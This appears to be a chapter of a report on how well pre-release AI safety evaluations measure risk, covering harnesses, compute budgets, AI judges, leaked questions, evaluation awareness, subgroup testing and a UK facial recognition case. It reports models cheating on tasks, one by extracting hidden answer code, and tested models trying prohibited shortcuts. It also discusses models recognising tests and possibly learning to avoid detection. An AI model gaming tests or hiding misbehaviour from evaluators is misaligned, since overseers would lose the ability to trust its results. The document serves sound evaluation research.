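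Extra computing often confounds such comparisons. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also found that better harnesses raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, but the higher-scoring harnesses used more computing, which may account for some of the gain. Extra computing doesn't explain Astra's gain, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every effort setting.

Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, so about 37 points of the apparent 92-point improvement came from changing the harness.

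ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. A common harness is fairer for comparing developers, but a release gate for dangerous capabilities should use the strongest setup that users or attackers could plausibly have, because a weaker one can let a dangerous model pass.

A tight compute limit can have the same effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers commonly allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million. Models could submit up to 999 answers. On the five benchmarks that didn't test hacking, the researchers ran every task both with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct.

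Larger budgets substantially improved results in hacking, advanced mathematics and several other areas. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A fixed limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate what this year's model can do. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the mathematics benchmark had only 12 problems and one of the two hacking benchmarks was a single long task, a simulated network attack called TLO.

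Telling a model when it is right may be realistic in a hacking test, even if it makes the test easier, because someone attacking a computer can often see whether an attack has worked. Such feedback would be much less realistic for a task whose result appears only after weeks of laboratory work.

For a capability test, the release file should list the harness, its settings, and the score at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer should also explain why that budget matches the relevant attacker's resources. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets are also useful because they show what people with few resources could do.

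### How to count cheating

Evaluators still have to decide which results count as successes. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, could not decide this for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

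| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as if it couldn't have done the task properly, while counting it as success gives credit for exploiting a bug that may exist only in the test. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

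METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests more on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities than on the time horizon.

Cheating is especially hard to score in hacking tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all five tried shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that breaks into the scoring system has not solved the assigned task, but it has shown hacking skill and a willingness to break rules, and an evaluator who records only a failure loses evidence of both.

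A bad scoring rule can also reward a model for doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that took no action passed 38% of one benchmark's airline booking tasks. Evaluators can easily check for this by running such an agent themselves. The check matters for safety tests because an agent that does nothing causes no harm, so it can score as safe.

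Wrong answer keys cause subtler errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures. Some agents had looked overconfident because their correct answers had been marked wrong.

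Evaluators should therefore set the rule for scoring cheating before the run, and the release file should state that rule and report the result under the reasonable alternatives. If all the rules lead to the same decision, the disagreement over scoring doesn't affect it. If the model passes under one rule and fails under another, the developer needs further evidence before relying on the result. The file should also give the number of cheating attempts, with examples, so reviewers can judge whether a shortcut would work outside the test.

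### Judges that agree and are still wrong

Developers of customer-service agents often use an automatic gate to choose between versions. One language model plays the customer, another scores the transcripts, and the developers deploy the version with the higher score. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared such a gate with a largely automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task, for example by making the right change in an airline's database. They tested 25 configurations of models from six providers in about 3,700 conversations.

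The main judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs (95% confidence interval about 12 to 50%), compared with under 1% of pairs that were far apart. A developer choosing between a model and a slightly modified version will often have to compare two agents this close.

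The average of four judges got exactly as many close pairs wrong as the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When the gate did not rank agents whose scores differed by no more than the noise, the error rate fell to about 15% of the pairs it still ranked. This is a reason to let a gate return "not evaluable".

Human approval was a poor standard for checking AI judges. Three people rated 150 conversations. The customer's task failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory and in 57.3% of all 150, so their satisfaction did not predict success. Two AI judges' ratings still correlated closely with the human ratings, at about 0.83 and 0.85. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its judge agrees with people when both are responding to a pleasant manner. A safety judge could have the same problem if it were checked against laypeople who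 found a dangerous medical answer clear and reassuring.

*GAUGE* also measured whether judges favour models from their own provider. Because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generally gave lower marks than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Bodhwani and colleagues compared the gap between the two judges' scores for Claude agents with the gap for other agents. By this measure, Opus gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. This did not change the ranking but could raise an agent's score above a fixed pass mark.

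Evidence from safety tests is mixed on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe and a GPT-4o judge rated 18% safe, while both rated 40% of Claude's answers safe. With 150 items in the comparison, the judges' difference on Gemini amounts to 12 answers at most. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges favour their own family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that earlier studies did not separate this bias from the judge's own ability at the task. A judge may miss a mistake in any model's answer if it would make the same mistake itself.

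Disagreement between judges may be a bigger problem than family bias. *MHSafeEval* (2026) also found no family bias when two judges classified replies from AI counsellors as harmful or harmless, but the judges agreed on only 41 to 62% of the replies, depending on the counsellor. Two judges deciding by coin toss would agree on about 50%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that disagreement between judges varies by safety criterion, and that a judge can contradict its own verdict when the same material is paraphrased or translated.

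Rare failures are even harder to measure with an AI judge, because most of its flags may be false alarms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to look for signs that models had sabotaged safety research. When people reviewed a sample of the flagged conversations, every flag was false. If the institute had published the judge's figures unchecked, it would have reported sabotage without a confirmed case.

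Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on such a measure for any scoring used to decide whether a system is deployed. One person chose both the papers and the threshold, so 0.80 is a starting point. High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct scores, because judges can make the same mistakes, as the four in *GAUGE* did.

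The file should include the judge's error rates and scores from a judge made by another provider. The reference answers should come from experts or from a check of what happened, and should cover enough borderline cases to show how the judge performs near the threshold, where its errors are most likely to change the decision.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports audits in which an agent stated test requirements that had been hidden from it in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor never did so. When the auditors changed the task to contradict those requirements, the agent still followed them. This is a useful control because an agent working from the instructions should have changed its answer.

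The leak can occur early in a model's development. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four public base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. When shown a few items from each of 20 benchmarks, some of the models wrote out other items, with questions, options and answers, that were not in the prompt.

The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack" score that marks every leaked question wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and auditors find that 28 of those 80 had leaked, its Anti-Hack score is 52%. This is a lower bound, because the model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without the leak.

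The effect of this correction on a release decision depends on what the test is for. Assuming that the model would have failed on the leaked prompts is cautious in a safeguard test, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it makes the model look less dangerous and could lead a developer to release it wrongly. A developer should not use a contamination adjustment to bring a model's dangerous-capability score below the threshold unless new questions confirm the lower score.

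Performance can be much worse on new prompts than on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen prompts for danger. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The public prompts tended to be openly harmful, while the new ones used a story or other context to disguise the harmful request. The drop could therefore have occurred because the model had memorised public prompts, because the new prompts were harder, or both. Either way, the public score poorly predicted how the guardrail would handle less obvious attacks.

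To isolate contamination, the same people would have to write one large set of prompts to one specification, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If a model trained later did better only on the public half, a difference in difficulty could not explain the gap.

The release file should say when each set of test questions became public and when the model's training data ended. It should also report any search for leaked questions in that data and the model's score on new questions of the same kind. A search that finds no leaked questions is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen their content when it could have learned from a paraphrase.

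### Models that recognise a test

New questions won't help if the model can tell that somebody is testing it. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, threatens behaviour tests in particular.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that in related work by the same organisations, training against scheming reduced hidden misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. The paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reported such mentions in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. These percentages come from different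 tests, so they don't show a trend.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Souly and colleagues had models act as a research assistant at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's commands. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers used it to recreate tasks from real coding sessions by institute staff, then asked models which version came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

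Despite the realistic surroundings, every model tested was more likely to identify a simulated session containing a sabotage scenario as a test than to identify a real session as one. Souly and colleagues think some of this suspicion may be unavoidable, because developers rarely give models such sensitive work. They argue that if developers began assigning it, the same suspicion would arise in real use, so the test would still represent that use.

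A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked the models directly, however, Opus was slightly better at distinguishing the sabotage tests from real use, so its lower rate of mentioning tests does not necessarily mean it was less aware of being tested.

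None of the four models in the study sabotaged the research. Souly and colleagues treat this as initial evidence, because a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

It is harder to establish whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots that could do something dangerous. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This difference fits the worry that tests understate danger, but it doesn't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because an obviously hazardous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model noted that the correct behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

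Changing a model's awareness that it is being tested gives better evidence of whether that awareness causes its behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity during a test and made it behave more as it does in real use. Such interventions require access to the model's internals and may affect more than its awareness.

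*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned testing so often. That was reasonable, although it left whoever had to decide on the release with less evidence.

For a behaviour test, the file should show how often the model's output mentioned testing, with separate results for runs with and without such mentions. It should also compare the test with real sessions, including sessions on similarly sensitive tasks if any exist. Testers sometimes rewind a conversation to an earlier point after the model's output expresses suspicion, then continue from there, so the file must show whether they counted the abandoned branch.

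### From the laboratory to real use

A controlled comparison can show that a harness, a judge or a hint that the model is being tested changes the result, but not how often customers will meet the same conditions. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced a standard simulated customer with a range of others, including impatient and anxious ones, the agents' average success rate on retail tasks fell from 47% to 27%. This shows that the standard customer was too easy, but the 27% would apply to a real retailer only if its mix of customers resembled the simulated mix.

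The simulations also introduce errors. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. Even the real sessions in the institute's realism check came from its own staff, whose coding work may differ greatly from that of other users.

The required standard also depends on how the agent is used. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone. An experiment can measure that accuracy, but the developer also has to know whether the person will notice the agent's errors.

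### What documentation can expose, and what stays hidden

Better documentation would expose many of these faults. If it states the computing budget, a reviewer can object that the budget is too small. If it gives results under several rules for handling cheating, the reviewer can see whether the choice of rule decided the outcome. It can also show that nobody compared the judge with experts, or that the questions had been public for years. Better tests can then correct these faults, though they require more resources.

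Other faults can go unnoticed even when the file is complete and honest. No current check reliably detects a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, or one that deliberately underperforms. A reviewer also cannot rule out that a better, untried method would bring out a dangerous ability.

A test result can be harder to interpret when it shows less misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened with a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

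A release file should therefore list these hidden faults as unresolved, along with how the decision would change if they were present. If a low capability score is the only reason to think a release is safe, an undetected fault could leave the public with no protection. The decision depends much less on the score being accurate if the developer has also tested its safeguards on the assumption that the model is dangerous.

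## Performance across languages, user groups and threat actors

A system can pass a safety test on average while failing one group of its users. It may give that group more unsafe answers, which scores can reveal. Alternatively, the test and its judge may miss more of the unsafe answers that the group receives, and those won't show up as failures in the scores.

Suppose the company launches its medical assistant in two languages, and the judge flags 2% of the answers in each. The judge wrongly flags safe answers at the same rate in both languages, but it catches a smaller share of the unsafe answers in the second.

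| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 2% | 2% |
| Judge's specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated true rate of unsafe answers | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Estimate below the 1.5% limit? | Yes | No |

If the company measured the judge's sensitivity only in the first language, it would calculate 1.3% for both languages and miss the problem. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because the judge would still miss half of the unsafe answers. Experts would have to check the judge on unsafe answers in the second language. If 2% of answers were actually unsafe, the company would need about 5,000 answers to find 100 unsafe ones.

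Sample size is the other difficulty. If the company divides its 300 prompts equally among ten languages, each gets 30. Even if all 30 answers are safe, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is about 9.5%, more than six times the limit. To show that every language meets the limit, the company needs at least 199 independent prompts in each, or 1,990 in total.

### What tests in many languages have found

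Government AI institutes tried out a common method in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including English, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third model judged the responses, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

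The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. These are averages, and the gap was larger on jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages, so a developer can't assume that its English results are the best case.

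The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what a usable sample needs and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted this, but the reviewer thought the response encouraged the test. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the usual gap between languages, so ranking languages by the judge's verdicts alone could easily give the wrong order.

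The institutes mostly ran each test once and had few reviewers per language. Their disagreement rates also mix missed failures with false alarms, so nobody can calculate the judge's sensitivity from them. Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some translated prompts no longer described anything malicious.

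*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by starting from local situations. A language model wrote scenarios for particular African countries, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, and people from those countries checked them. The dataset has about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Wolof. Nearly half of the guardrail models that screened these prompts scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%, because about half of the prompts are unsafe.

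Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their answers were too garbled to be useful. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as safe would therefore overstate how well the model's safeguards work, and the apparent safety would disappear once the model learned the language better.

How testers count garbled answers can substantially change the measured unsafe rate. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on harmful prompts. GPT-4o judged 9 of 314 English responses unsafe, or 3%. In Swahili it judged 129 unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The Swahili unsafe rate is 41% if the total includes invalid responses and 59% if it excludes them. Evaluators should report invalid responses separately in every language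 so that readers can calculate both rates.

### Checking the judge in each language

Evaluators often check their judge model on a mixture of languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 responses. Bilingual reviewers checked a 5% sample covering all the languages, and their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o was about 0.64. This is a better check than many benchmarks get, but the judge could be good in Hindi and nearly useless in another language, and a single figure for all 12 would not show the difference. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore asks whether researchers validated the judge in each language and gave statistical confidence for each.

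Raw agreement can mislead even within one language. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges rated the same answers in English and in five translations. On questions about topics such as financial advice, one judge's verdicts on whether the model had refused matched across languages 99.9% of the time, but its agreement after correction for chance was zero. The model almost never refused, so a judge that always answered "no" would have looked just as consistent. Safety tests before a release have the same imbalance because most answers are safe, so a judge's record on the few unsafe answers is much more informative than its raw agreement.

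### Dialect, age and distress

Research on dialects has mostly found that judges flag too much. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Human labels were part of the cause. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. A developer that checked its judge against the original labels would have found good agreement, because the judge and the labels shared the same bias.

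Those classifiers are old and their error rates don't describe current models, but the kind of error still matters for a release gate. Suppose the medical assistant gives unsafe answers 1% of the time to everyone, and the judge catches 80% of them. If the judge's specificity is 99% for standard English and 98% for another dialect, it will flag 1.8% of answers in standard English and 2.8% in the dialect. The assistant would appear less safe in the dialect even though it isn't. If the company also used the judge to block answers, speakers of the dialect would have harmless answers blocked twice as often.

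An assistant that people turn to in distress also has to recognise emotion. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in texts dense with African American Vernacular English as in other texts, and that the best models wrongly detected anger more often in the dialect. The study tested emotion detection, not safety, but an assistant that mistakes distress for anger may respond badly to someone who needs help. Judges' frequent disagreement about AI counsellors' replies showed that they have trouble here too.

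For good ethical reasons, testers usually imitate children and people in crisis instead of recruiting them, but the imitation can make the test too easy. If a test prompt begins "I'm 14", the result applies only to users who state their age, which many teenagers won't do. A tester can run the same conversation with the age stated, with it hinted at through mentions of school or parents, and with it left out. If the assistant is careful only when a user states an age, the developer can't claim that it is safe for minors.

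### The facial recognition system that police kept using

Police in the UK can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office (the interior ministry) commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes tests with pictures of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The testers searched for these people among about 180,000 police photographs. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any match above the threshold was false.

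| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, all | White people | Asian people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was higher than either figure, while the rate for Black men was 0.4%. The rate was 3.3% for people aged 12 to 20 and 0.1% for those over 41. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches for anyone, but a gap opened in missed matches, with the software finding 98% of Asian people and 87% of Black people.

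Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold. This cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the decision within weeks, after forces complained that they were losing leads. The police didn't know how many of the lost matches were correct. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, although real searches often use worse pictures.

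Nobody seems to have decided beforehand how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable, or how many leads the police would give up to remove it. The chiefs therefore had to set a limit after they knew how many leads it would lose them. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could have objected, but its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says it had only just learned of the bias.

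The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that its replacement algorithm can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. While preparing the replacement, the Home Office relied on trained staff to catch false matches. But Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inspectors later found investigators who had acted on matches without corroborating them. The inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

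The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, inconsequential for the people affected, or not statistically significant. The last criterion makes a small test easier to pass, because differences in a small test are rarely significant. At a threshold of 0.85, for instance, the software produced false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to assess.

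Essex Police had this problem with different software, which scans crowds for wanted or missing people. A Cambridge University study found that it identified Black people on the list significantly more often than others, and the force paused its use. The laboratory's own test found no significant difference at a threshold of 55. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police says it chose that setting after weighing both studies. The two findings are compatible, because a real difference can fall short of significance in one test. A stricter rule would fix the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the upper bound on the measured difference to stay below it, so that a test that was too small would fail to clear the system.

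### Choosing the groups before the test

A developer can't test every group, and if it chooses groups after seeing the results, it can leave out those with embarrassing results. The police test covered the largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records. The AI institutes chose languages that their staff spoke fluently. Both choices were practical, but they tend to leave out small groups and groups for which reviewers are hard to find.

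In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (March 2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked for evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare to report results by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. They also asked NIST to treat discriminatory output as worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies. When the alliance tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, its staff found invented content and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

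The letter is strongest on what to look for and how to respond. It asks NIST to recommend a course of action when an evaluation finds harm, but it doesn't propose sample sizes or say how large a difference should block a release. Protected characteristics also leave out some groups that matter for safety, such as patients who take several medicines.

For the medical assistant, the company could start by listing everyone it intends to serve, then add groups it has reason to worry about, such as speakers of a language with little training data. It should add a combination, such as older patients writing in their second language, when the two factors could plausibly worsen each other's effects. The list must also cover people who never use the system. In a police search, a false match harms someone whose picture is in the database, and a parent may ask the assistant about a child's dose. The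 company should date the list before testing and exclude from its claim any group it doesn't test.

### Small samples and many comparisons

A company with few prompts in one language can use results from other languages to improve its estimate. A statistical model can do this by moving each group's estimate towards the average, and moving it further when the group has less data. Suppose the assistant gives 2 unsafe answers to 30 prompts in Amharic, or 6.7%, while the average elsewhere is 1%. If the model gives that average the weight of 100 prompts, the Amharic estimate becomes (2 + 1) / (30 + 100), or 2.3%. This is usually more accurate than 6.7%, because extreme results in small samples are often luck. But if the assistant really is less safe in Amharic, the method makes the problem look smaller than it is. The company should report both figures and collect more Amharic prompts before it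 decides whether to release the assistant.

Repeated tests on the same people add less information than the same number of tests on different people. The 60 Black women in the police test would account for roughly 590 of the searches if they had an average share. If those searches were independent, the standard error on the women's 9.9% rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reported 2.6, which suggests that some faces produced many of the false matches. Recruiting more women would have reduced the uncertainty more than taking extra pictures of the same ones.

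Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes wrongly. If the company launches in each language that passes, and all ten are exactly at the limit, this probability is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The company can reduce it to 5% by allowing only a 0.5% chance of error per language, which takes 351 prompts in each language with no unsafe answers, instead of 199.

If the company will launch only when all ten languages pass, it doesn't need this correction, because a language over the limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. But this rule can produce many false fails. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% in every language, far below the limit, would pass all ten 199-prompt tests only about 14% of the time. Larger tests that permit a few unsafe answers would wrongly fail it less often.

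Searching for differences between groups calls for another method. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared how often safety filters flag text about different identity groups and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported differences. The National Physical Laboratory made no such correction and pointed out that corrections can hide real differences. In a release decision, an uncorrected difference is enough reason to test further, but a public claim that one group fares worse should rest on a difference that remains significant after correction.

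### An average or the worst group?

Suppose 90% of the assistant's patients write in English and get unsafe answers 1% of the time, and the other 10% write in a language where the rate is 5%. The average is 1.4%, so the assistant passes, although the smaller group faces five times the risk. A company that cares only about total harm may prefer to use the average. A worst-group threshold prevents a low rate in one group from offsetting a high rate in another.

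The worst observed result is a poor estimate of the true rate in the worst group. If ten languages all had a true rate of 1% and the company sent 100 prompts in each, there would be a 56% chance that at least one language showed a rate of 3% or more. The company should look at the upper bound on the rate for each group it named in advance.

A reasonable gate for common harms has an overall limit and a limit for each named group. If a group has too little data, the gate should return "not evaluable" and the company should launch without that group. The group limits could be looser than the overall limit. Showing that a rate is below 3% takes 99 prompts with no unsafe answers, half as many as for 1.5%, but the company would then have to say openly that it accepts twice the risk for smaller groups. Group limits should apply to failure rates, because the four-fifths comparison of pass rates would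 miss most differences of this size.

### Attackers choose their own group

For catastrophic misuse, a user's race or sex matters much less than the attacker's skill and resources, the language of the request, and how the attacker gets access to the model. Unlike patients, attackers can choose which group they belong to. For example, someone who speaks only English can translate a request into Swahili and translate the answer back.

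An average over languages is the wrong measure for a safeguard test because attackers can choose which language to use. GPT-4o judged about 13% of Llama 3 8B's responses unsafe across the ten languages it assessed, but 41% of those in Swahili. An attacker who knew this would use Swahili. Some of those unsafe answers may have been too poor to use, and newer models probably refuse more, but the developer still has to guard against attacks in the language where the safeguards are weakest.

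Safeguards also differ by access route. A company may filter conversations in its app, offer business customers less restricted access, and give approved security researchers more freedom. Attackers who steal or fake an approved account can avoid the safeguards on ordinary accounts. If people can download the model, they can remove the safeguards entirely.

Evaluators should report capability test results separately for different kinds of attacker. A novice may need help with every step, whereas an expert may need only the answer to one hard question, so a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work is weak evidence of how much a trained virologist would gain. For each result, evaluators should state the training, money, time and tools they assume the attacker has.

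Three kinds of attacker, ten languages and four routes make 120 combinations, and testing each with 199 prompts would take nearly 24,000 prompts. Testers can instead search for the combinations with the highest failure rates and concentrate on those. The combination that looks worst after a wide search may look that bad partly by chance, so testers should measure its failure rate again on new prompts. An attack that works repeatedly can't be dismissed as chance, however the testers found it.

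### Cost, privacy and groups too small to test

Checking answers costs more than writing extra prompts. The medical company needed about 1,500 expert-checked safe answers to measure its judge's specificity in one language, so it would need about 15,000 for ten. It would also have to find doctors who read languages such as Wolof or Telugu. The network of AI institutes agrees in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, but leaves open what evaluators should prioritise with limited money, staff and time. The civil rights coalition would apply the heaviest requirements only in high-stakes fields. Developers could also share prompts and expert labels, as long as they kept some prompts private so that models couldn't train on them.

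Privacy is a more serious objection to collecting data about real users. Most people wouldn't want to tell a chatbot company their race or medical history for its statistics. Essex Police doesn't routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, which protects that information but makes it harder to see whom the system affects. Testing volunteers, as the police study did, avoids much of the conflict between privacy and measurement. But volunteers may behave differently from real users, and actors' portraits are easier to match than blurred security footage. A company that publishes no group results can avoid the expense and the privacy problem, but it has no basis for saying that its product works equally well for everyone. Unsupported claims of fairness can bring penalties.

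For some groups, such as patients with a rare disease, there will never be enough data for a tight upper bound on the assistant's error rate. The company could send their medication questions to a pharmacist, which protects them without an accurate estimate of that rate. It could also leave such groups out of the release, but people whose language the assistant doesn't support may still use it in English, so the company would need to test how it handles questions from people who don't write English well.

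## Whether results before release predicted what happened afterwards

A developer that lets a system through a release gate is forecasting that the system will behave acceptably once people use it. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which test results predict later outcomes. Evaluators measure it by recording the forecast, observing the system in use and comparing the two. This comparison is the most direct check on a gate because it shows whether the forecast came true, while an accurate judge and unpublished questions only make the forecast more believable.

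### Why the comparison is hard to make

A developer never sees how a blocked system would have behaved in use. Data from after release can therefore show that an evaluation passed an unsafe system but not that it blocked a safe one, so an evaluation that is far too strict can appear to make no mistakes. A limited release provides some of the missing data, although users chosen because they are trustworthy may behave differently from the public.

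Safeguards also affect what happens after release. Suppose one model scores high on a hacking test, so its developer restricts access, while another scores low and is released to everyone. If the second model then causes more incidents, the restrictions on the first may explain the difference, even if the test ranked the models correctly. The evaluator should forecast what will happen with the planned safeguards in place, and after release count blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

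Severe harms are too rare to compare with evaluation results from before release, so researchers usually try to predict something more common, such as how often a model gives a forbidden answer or whether a novice can finish a laboratory procedure with a model's help.

### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

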